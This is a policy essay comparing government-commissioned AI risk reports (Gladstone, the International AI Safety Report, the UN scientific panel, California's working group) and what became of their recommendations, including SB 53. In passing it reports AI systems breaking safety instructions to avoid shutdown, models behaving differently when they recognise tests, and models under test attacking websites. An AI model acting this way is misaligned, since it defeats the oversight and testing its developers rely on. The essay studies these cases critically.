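TIME and CNN correctly described the report in their headlines as commissioned by the government. Some smaller outlets were less careful. The radio station WIOD headlined its story *State Dept: AI Poses 'Extinction-Level' Threat Recommends Federal AI Agency* (2024) and told readers that the department had "compiled the report". TweakTown, a technology site, first used the phrase "commissioned by" but two paragraphs later called it "the US State Department report". Anyone who read only the WIOD headline would have thought the State Department had officially concluded that AI might wipe out humanity, but the report's first page says that the conclusion was not the department's.

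The Christian news organisation WORLD headlined its article *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI*. This was accurate but misleading. The State Department was part of the administration, but only one fund in one of its bureaus had ordered the study, and the White House showed no interest in the result.

Campaigners had reason to stress the government's role. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reproduced a Future of Life Institute post saying that a report commissioned by the US government had "identified" urgent national security risks, a word that suggests the matter was settled. Control AI, another group that campaigns for limits on the technology, told TheStreet it was "heartening to see this taken seriously at the highest levels". That phrase overstated the standing of a $250,000 study paid for from a nonproliferation fund.

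Gladstone AI encouraged this reading a little in June 2024, when its guide for members of Congress called the original report the "first-ever AI National Security Action Plan", which sounds like a policy that a president has signed. Jeremie Harris had told VentureBeat that the department wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", which seems inconsistent with a report that proposes new crimes.

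Mowshowitz saw some benefit in the official label, because newcomers who thought extinction was a subject for cranks might feel "social permission" to consider it once a government had paid for a report. He is probably right, and this explains why so many people dropped the word "commissioned". But government sponsorship doesn't strengthen the evidence, and readers who trust the report because of it have been misled about who endorses its conclusions.

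### Mark Beall's super PAC

Beall, the third author, co-founded a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety without waiting to see how the report would be received. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Beall told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, this was the first one devoted to AI safety. He described the group as bipartisan, though his co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. The group had some initial money from donors it did not name and planned to raise millions for a national campaign to educate voters.

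VentureBeat found it strange that the PAC launched on the same day as a supposedly non-political report. Jeremie Harris said Gladstone had nothing to do with the timing. Beall made the separation harder to believe when he praised Gladstone for a great service and added, "now, the real work begins", meaning getting a law through Congress. Critics could now point out that one of the report's authors was raising money to campaign for AI safety legislation.

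There is little record of the PAC after its launch, and no sign that it raised the millions it sought. Its stated goal was for Congress to pass an AI safety law by the end of 2024, which did not happen. Beall moved to the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that lobbies Congress about the dangers of uncontrolled superintelligence. He is now its president and has testified before Congress, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall* page. congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists $130,000 of lobbying in four filings, which is small by Washington standards.

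Other people built the kind of operation Beall had described. By June 2026 Public First Action, an AI safety advocacy group tied to three PACs, said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that. On the other side, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC for lighter regulation funded by technology executives and investors, had $31.5 million left at the end of June after giving $20 million to its affiliates.

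### The main recommendations in late 2026

Congress has not created the Frontier AI Systems Administration or any other agency that licenses AI developers. In October 2026, *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) was still arguing that the law should cover how companies develop and test models as well as how they release them. That summer, badly designed experiments at AI companies had led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models involved, so rules about release would not have helped.

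A licensing system like the one Gladstone proposed would have given a regulator some power at that earlier stage. The incidents also make more credible an anonymous insider's account, in the report, of a lab that tested poorly understood agents without monitoring or controls. In 2024, readers could reasonably wonder how much one such story proved. By 2026, the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to a report that MacCarthy and Beier cite.

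Gladstone's fallback was to ask companies to follow the interim rules voluntarily. Voluntary promises have not lasted well. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic, the top-ranked company, received only a C+, though the institute grades harshly and wants stricter regulation.

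The federal government has moved away from what Gladstone wanted on computation. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the order that Patterson had praised, including its reporting rule for the largest training runs. Congress has not replaced it with a limit on training. In September 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected even a temporary halt. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His reason recalls Mowshowitz's question about why China would sign a treaty. Allen's forecast has held so far, though the summer's incidents might have counted as the kind of shock he had in mind.

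When the Gladstone report proposed restricting model weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was already collecting public comments on open models. Its notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available*, set a deadline of 27 March 2024 and said the responses would go into a report to the president. That July, the NTIA recommended against restricting the publication of weights "at this time". It wanted the government to pay for people and equipment to monitor the risks instead, according to Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's Balanced Approach Supporting Open Foundation Models While Tackling AI Misuse*.

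One department had paid for advice to consider a ban urgently, while another told the president that a ban was premature. The second opinion carried much more weight because the president had asked for it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan encourages companies to publish open models.

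US policy comes closest to Gladstone's recommendations on chip controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, so Gladstone was asking it to expand existing controls. Mowshowitz called chip controls the plan's only concrete rule and noted that nearly everyone agreed with them in principle. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. Gladstone's more unusual idea, to tie export licences to chips that can reveal large training runs, does not appear to have become a general requirement.

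Funding for safety research is harder to judge. In late 2023, before Gladstone delivered its report, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and develop standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for investment in research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which is close to what Gladstone proposed, but the plan itself provided no money. Later grants from the State Department fund that paid Gladstone were mainly for other kinds of work.

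### Who gives the report credit

The overlap between the Gladstone report's recommendations and later policy is weak evidence that the report had influence. Chip controls and a federal body for AI safety existed before the report was finished, and officials acted against its recommendations on model weights and training limits.

The people who most clearly credit the report are connected with it. Gladstone based its guide for Congress on the report and urged members to explore licensing, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Beall's biography at FAS, a science policy organisation, calls it a "seminal report on frontier AI risks for the State Department". Neither the guide nor the biography shows that an official changed a decision because of the report.

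In his 2025 comments, Harris, the report's lead author, described whole government offices that now took AGI seriously, whereas in 2023 "you'd be lucky to find a single individual" who did. If the report contributed to that change, it had the gradual kind of influence that Carol Weiss described, which a list of enacted recommendations would not capture. But Harris gave the most credit to *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 without a government commission. He wrote that by the end of that year "everyone in the relevant spaces" had read it. This is one insider's impression, and "everyone" is surely an exaggeration, but it is more credible because Harris had an incentive to credit his own report instead.

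## Scientific reports commissioned by many governments, 2023 to 2026

The Gladstone report made recommendations to one government. In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain had ordered a report that would summarise the evidence on advanced AI and make no recommendations. Both the United States and China attended. The countries there agreed on very little about regulation, but they could agree to ask scientists what was known.

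Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, became the chair. The *International AI Safety Report* has since appeared in an interim version, two full editions and two short updates. In 2025 the United Nations set up a second body with a similar mandate, which Bengio co-chairs.

### Who writes the safety report and who comments on it

Britain does most of the work of running the project. Bengio (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, thanked the British government for starting and supporting the process, and said the government had agreed to leave the scientists completely independent. Eight of the ten people in that edition's secretariat came from Britain's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the government, and the other two came from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio then led. Britain therefore bears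 much of the cost of a report that appears in the name of about 30 governments. The Crown owns the copyright.

The writers are mostly academics and researchers at nonprofits, and they decide what the text says. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to a government-nominated panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers use the comments "where appropriate".

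Each government nominates one person to the panel. In 2025 some nominees were professors and others were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The 2026 edition adds that the panel gave "technical feedback only". A nominee can point out an error or a missing study but can't veto a sentence, and a country's name on the list does not commit its government to the findings. Governments have more power over the text at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary line by line, which also makes it harder for them to disown.

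Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had not been on the 2025 list. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the 2025 reviewers, was no longer listed. Asking the companies makes sense because they know things about their models that nobody else does. But while the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments, this project does not appear to, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI or Meta wanted changed.

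### Keeping up with the subject

The writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored far better than any earlier model on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the report saying that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written, and that o3 had done well on a test of abstract reasoning that he had thought out of reach until recently.

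The team published two updates before the next edition, apparently because it thought a year was too long to wait. A short "Key Update" in October 2025 covered new capabilities, which came largely from training models to reason step by step, and the difficulty of monitoring such models. A second update, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

Even so, the numbers go out of date quickly. The February 2026 edition says AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. By July the UN panel was citing a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the half-hour figure was probably too low by the summer.

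How fast AI will improve is also the question on which the contributors disagree most visibly. Their wording changed from one edition to the next:

| Edition | Summit it was written for | Countries that nominated experts | Future progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Seoul | 30 | Experts variously expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Paris | 30 | Anything from slow to extremely rapid; Bengio's late note adds that the pace may stay high or accelerate |
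| Second full edition, February 2026 | Delhi | 29 | Progress to 2030 could plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically; current trends fit continued improvement |

The range has hardly narrowed, and a forecast that runs from a plateau to dramatic acceleration can't easily be wrong. But the later wording is more useful because it includes an end date and what might cause each outcome. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, while AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. The 2026 report also uses scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

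The breadth reflects the differing views of the people who took part, which a single confident forecast could not have represented accurately. The senior advisers to both full editions included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects institutions to adopt AI much more slowly than its builders predict.

Bengio is more direct when he speaks for himself. In July 2026 he told reporters that there was "no evidence" for some researchers' view that AI had reached a plateau, though he added that companies' progress could still stall the following month.

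### Which governments backed it

The United States was the only country on the 2025 list that did not nominate anyone in 2026. The other 29 all did so again, including China, India, France and Saudi Arabia, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The new edition's summary refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate only because it includes the organisations. Readers could easily miss that one of the 30 countries from 2025 had left.

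Bengio confirmed before the Delhi summit that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear why. Officials may have disliked the contents or been withdrawing from international projects in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment.

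American support for the 2025 edition was already thin. The Biden administration had chosen Khan, and the report came out nine days after Donald Trump returned to office. The report recommended no policies, but the United States still declined to be associated with it in 2026. Because American support was already thin, this refusal matters less as a judgement on the science than as a sign of how little avoiding recommendations had achieved with the government that has the most influence over leading AI companies.

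### Paris, Delhi and the critics

In a joint foreword to the 2025 edition, the French and British ministers for AI promised that the report would lay the foundation for discussion at the Paris summit that February. There is little sign that it did. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Within days, Britain changed the name of the institute that supplied most of the report's secretariat from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

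The host in Delhi was more welcoming. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition in which he linked safety to inclusion and called fair access to computing power and data essential. The foreword takes a policy position, although the report itself does not. China Daily, a state newspaper, stressed the report's mention of China's own safety framework and of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Each government could find something in the report that suited it, which is probably one reason 29 of them stayed involved.

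People inside and outside the project have complained that the report is too alarmed. Ireland's nominee dissented in the interim version, objecting that its tone was so negative that policymakers might conclude nothing would help. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has dismissed fears of human extinction. The writers answer that they were asked to study risks. The 2025 edition states that AI is helpful most of the time, in most applications, and that people will enjoy its full benefits only if its risks are managed. This is a fair defence of the report's subject matter, but it doesn't settle whether the tone was right.

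In 2026 the report also became narrower. The writers dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable models. They also dropped a section on the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. Bengio and colleagues say they made the change after consultation, and that a narrower report would complement the UN's new panel. This division of labour will work only if the panel covers the omitted problems, which include some of the best documented and some that matter most to poorer countries.

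### How the UN chose its panel

An earlier group of advisers to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended the UN panel, as Minkara explains on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington. World leaders committed to it in 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a separate forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

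More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Guterres proposed 40 of them in February 2026 for three-year terms. The United States requested a recorded vote on the list, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

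The United States argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Ukraine said it abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. The United Nations recorded that Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The panel still included two Americans. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

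The panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work, and UN staff ran the secretariat. A week after the panel's first report came out, Virginia Dignum and four colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had once threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its passage on long-term risks.

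The panel could have made that criticism harder to make by listing its members' employers as well as their countries. Some members work for companies with a large stake in AI. Silvio Savarese, for example, is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Joëlle Barral is a research director at Google DeepMind. The safety report does give an affiliation for every contributor, and its 2025 edition notes that one adviser, Pascale Fung, had contributed before taking a job at Meta.

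### The report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety. Its summary of progress relies on test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

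The panel shares Gladstone's worry that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and adds that the model may have memorised the answers. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own products and choose which results to show governments. The panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill", which it considers worse than the independent assessment required for medicines and aircraft. It reports laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and says that no one has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

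Much of the report is about power and money. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack people who can assess the most advanced systems. Language also matters. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

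On other questions, the panel admits it doesn't know. It draws no firm conclusion about employment. One American study found that employment had fallen by about 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or pay. The panel also doesn't say how likely AI is to help someone start a pandemic. It leaves out military AI, the main subject of the 2018 US commission, because the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses.

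Ressa called the findings the floor of the members' concern, meaning the minimum that 40 people could agree on. No member had to endorse every point. Such a process can also reach agreement by being vague, and Eryk Salvaggio thinks this one did. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel defines AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them, and that this attempt at neutrality is a political choice that favours developers.

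He is right about the definition, but the panel is more explicit about responsibility elsewhere. It says private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. As Salvaggio acknowledges, it blames harm mainly on choices about design and deployment. Bengio also told reporters at the launch that AI was not "some God-given thing" and that societies could steer it.

The two reports share contributors and one draws on the other, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) records that experts at a private discussion in July saw international views on AI risk converging, partly because of these reports. But Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least four more members of the UN panel had written for the safety report or advised on it. Amandeep Singh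 Gill, the UN's representative on the safety report's 2025 panel, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel also cites the safety report repeatedly, including for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", which is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late.

### How governments and companies answered

Guterres was more willing than the panel to give advice. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva a few days later. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, supported a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

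Governments had also told the organisers their priorities beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building up their own AI capacity first, and that most of the other groups consulted chose safety. The panel's pages on computing power and local languages were therefore more likely to interest ministers than its pages on loss of control. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, so the UN may have competition as the place where governments discuss AI.

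None of the largest AI companies seems to have published a reply to the panel. Several of their leaders joined another UN-linked body that month, the AI for Good Global Commission, alongside heads of state. They include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Andy Jassy of Amazon, who had served on the US commission on AI. The new commission's stated priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people still offline, a much more comfortable subject for companies than the panel's finding about developer goodwill.

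### Should such a report recommend anything?

According to the United Nations transcript, reporters at the launch kept asking the co-chairs what governments should do. An Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. He said that mixing facts with preferences undermines the facts. Ressa said the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it left policy out.

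This argument has some merit. The panel's members include citizens of the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and they agreed on a text in weeks. They probably would not have agreed on whether to license AI developers. The EU's experts, who did have to propose rules, gave up their "red lines" to reach a consensus. A government that dislikes a recommendation can also use it as an excuse to reject the evidence in the same report.

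But members still bargain over the findings when a report makes no recommendations. Ressa's "floor" is what remained after they had negotiated over the most contested ones. The rule against recommendations also did not win over the United States, which declined to back the safety report and voted against the UN panel in the same month, though it might have opposed a report full of proposals even more strongly.

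The rule is also difficult to keep. The United Nations panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" in languages that AI serves badly, and that a fund proposed by Guterres may help. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. These are mildly worded recommendations, and the last one favours the UN, which created the panel and staffs its secretariat. Ressa also gave advice at the launch, when she told reporters that better policy would target the systems that spread persuasive content rather than individual posts.

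A reporter from Agence France-Presse put the opposing case most sharply. She said the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change, and it "didn't work" until scientists began telling governments what to do. That simplifies the history, because the IPCC still avoids prescribing policy, and the scientists who campaign do so in their own names, as Bengio and Ressa also do. Unlike the AI reports, the IPCC has a summary approved by governments, and those governments meet every year to negotiate under a treaty. They often ignore the science, but other countries can object at the meetings when they do.

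The UN expects the Global Dialogue to make the recommendations. Tanner and colleagues point out that the panel's members serve until 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. If governments do not extend that mandate, the panel will keep producing evidence after the Dialogue has ended. The evidence dilemma makes this worse, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late, and a report that describes the problem without recommending a response gives a reluctant minister a respectable reason to wait for the next edition.

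Scientists could go further and compare the likely effects of several policies, including doing nothing, without recommending one. The IPCC does this when it sets out different ways to cut emissions and what each would require. This would not be a large step for the safety report, because its chapters on risk management already describe which safeguards work and how well. California's experts took a bigger step in 2025, when they used much of the same evidence to recommend policy to a single state that could write it into law.

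## California's expert report and the law that followed, 2024 to 2025

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI and asked three experts how the state should approach the subject. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. The path from request to statute is better documented than for most commissioned reports on AI, because the legislature's staff compared the bill with the experts' report.

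Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 1047's provisions. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a plan to prevent critical harm and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have set standards for them. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

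Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener made some of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted any rules to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and the experts were supposed to provide something like this.

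### Who wrote the report and who paid

Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Most of the other authors came from the same three institutions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 authors and 24 outside reviewers but no funder, budget or contract. The authors' employers presumably went on paying their salaries. That would save the state money, but it leaves less of a record than even the Gladstone award, which was publicly announced with a price.

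The report lists each author's university or think tank but not their company ties or investments, which it should have disclosed. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. She had also argued against the bill in Fortune that August, before Newsom vetoed it and gave her part of the job of writing the report. Chayes had spent more than twenty years at Microsoft, where she ran research labs. The reviewers' views on the bill were more mixed, and two of them, Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, had publicly supported it.

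In December 2024 the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a timetable, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). It ended with a disclaimer that the work "does not represent the positions of their institutions", which they repeated in the draft and the final report. This disclaimer distances the authors' employers from the text and does not mention the governor, whereas the one on the Gladstone report distanced the government.

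The distinction mattered for Berkeley because its parent, the University of California, had a stake in the legislation. SB 1047 and SB 53 both provided for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, and SB 53 requires officials to try to place it within the university. The university registered support for SB 53. The report did not promote the cluster and treated public funding for computing as outside its scope.

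### The draft and the comment form

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April through an online form with five optional questions. It received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academics, companies and civil society groups. Because the group promised not to publish individual responses or say who had made them, nobody outside it can tell which companies commented or what they asked for.

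Confidentiality may have encouraged people to be frank, particularly those who worked for AI companies. It also let a company privately request something it would have been embarrassed to request in public. The only public comments are those that commenters chose to release. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, the lawyers Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) wrote about liability and insurance, among other subjects. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, also released its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*.

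According to the group's summary of the comments, some people objected to the report's comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, pointing out that AI developers already publish safety reports voluntarily. Others disputed whether regulators should use the amount of computation as a threshold at all. The group wrote that it "maintains different views" on many of these criticisms.

The final report came out on 17 June. Bommasani and colleagues had added several paragraphs on danger, and wrote that evidence of it had grown in the three months since the draft. OpenAI had said in April that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Nearly all the new evidence on weapons came from the companies' own publications. This supports the report's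 case for compulsory disclosure, since the state was relying on information that companies could stop publishing at any time.

They also made smaller changes: they strengthened the argument against regulating based on computation alone, addressed the constitutional limits on forcing companies to speak, and considered whistleblowers who are not employees. They said more about how state and federal rules fit together, at a time when some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

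### What the experts recommended

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy sums up its approach as "trust but verify" and does not argue for or against any bill. Its eight principles are very general, though the chapters behind them are more specific. One principle is that thresholds "should be designed to align with sound governance goals". The US commission on AI had sent Congress draft legislation, but California's experts left politicians to decide what the principles meant in practice.

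The report's main proposal was to require developers to tell the public more. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, and his colleagues cite an index that scores large AI developers on how much they disclose. In 2024 the average score was 32% for where training data came from, 31% for what the developer did to reduce risks and 15% for how people used the model after release. Bommasani had also led work on the index. Because some of them had spent years measuring disclosure, he and his co-authors knew the subject well but were also likely to conclude that disclosure was important.

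The report's historical evidence is less convincing. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, and oil companies privately made accurate forecasts of global warming while telling the public that the science was uncertain. The authors say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. These cases show that a company can know about a risk and conceal it, but not how well a disclosure law would work for AI, because the authors chose industries whose history was already known to have gone badly.

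"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" argued that disclosure would not be enough, because developers do not fully understand their own models. It called for independent researchers to test the models. Many companies' terms of service prohibit such testing or leave it unclear whether a researcher could lose access or be sued. The report proposed a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who look for flaws in the public interest.

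The California Report on Frontier AI Policy identified a gap in whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. An AI company could release a model that violates its own safety policy without doing anything illegal. The report suggested that legislators consider also protecting good-faith warnings about risk. It left open whether to cover contractors, because wider protection would cost companies more.

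The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also proposed a system for reporting harm after release, similar to those for aircraft and vaccines. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The list of reportable events would start short, so that officials are not overwhelmed, and grow as they learn. Some of its authors had already recommended such a system to the federal government as members of an advisory committee.

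The chapter on thresholds compares four ways to decide which developers a law covers: the size of the company, the cost of the model, its results on tests, and the number of people who use it. Like Gladstone's report, the California report recognises that better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computation. Computation is also a poor guide to how people will use a model, so the report concludes that it should at most be a first filter. It also raises doubts about thresholds based on company size, because DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese developer, had built a very influential model. The report says that whichever threshold legislators choose, someone should be able to change what it measures as well as the number.

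The report's account of the risks relies heavily on the *International AI Safety Report*. Four of the California report's authors had also contributed to the international one, and Bengio reviewed the draft. The report therefore applied an existing scientific consensus to California, which was probably all the state could expect in nine months.

### From recommendations to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The experts' draft report came ten weeks later. At first the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, both carried over from SB 1047, and the state senate passed it 37 to 0.

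After the final report, Wiener amended the bill to require AI developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. In July an Assembly committee strengthened the bill further. The committee's earlier analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), presents several of the committee's amendments as recommendations from the report, including yearly outside audits from 2030. In early September, a week before the session ended, Wiener cut the bill back to meet opponents' objections. The bill had unanimous support until it regulated AI companies. The senate approved the final text, which regulated them only lightly, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

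The table compares the report with the law Newsom signed.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments | Adopted |
| Publish data sources and information on how people use models | Nothing comparable; a separate 2024 law covers training data | Absent |
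| Independent assessment | Developers must say how they use outside assessors, but need not hire any | Weakened |
| Safe harbor for independent researchers | None | Absent |
| Broader whistleblower protection | Covers some warnings about danger as well as violations of SB 53, but only from employees who work on safety risks | Adopted in part |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users | A state office receives both, but the definition of an incident is narrow | Adopted in part |
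| Do not rely on computation alone; be wary of company size | Covers models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Partly contrary to the advice |
| Keep thresholds and measurements up to date | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them | Weakened |

The biggest loss was the audits. The report's slogan is "trust but verify," but without audits SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. The law does include one useful check, which is that a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

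The final version also protects fewer whistleblowers. The July version covered employees in general and contractors, while the final one covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would have to rely on older laws, which is the gap the experts had described. Outside testers hired to find dangerous behaviour are no longer covered either.

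The report gives more support to SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, because it recommended starting with a short list. But under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere by AI models under test would probably not have qualified on those grounds, as nobody is known to have been hurt. A model deceiving its developer counts even without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California may therefore not receive reports of many near misses, which the aviation system praised in the report collects because they can warn of a crash.

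Some of Wiener's September changes were stricter on companies. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered the number to 50. But the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Under SB 1047, a fine of 10% of the computing bill would have been around $10 million for a model that cost $100 million, although those fines were for causing harm and SB 53's are for failing to publish, report or follow a framework.

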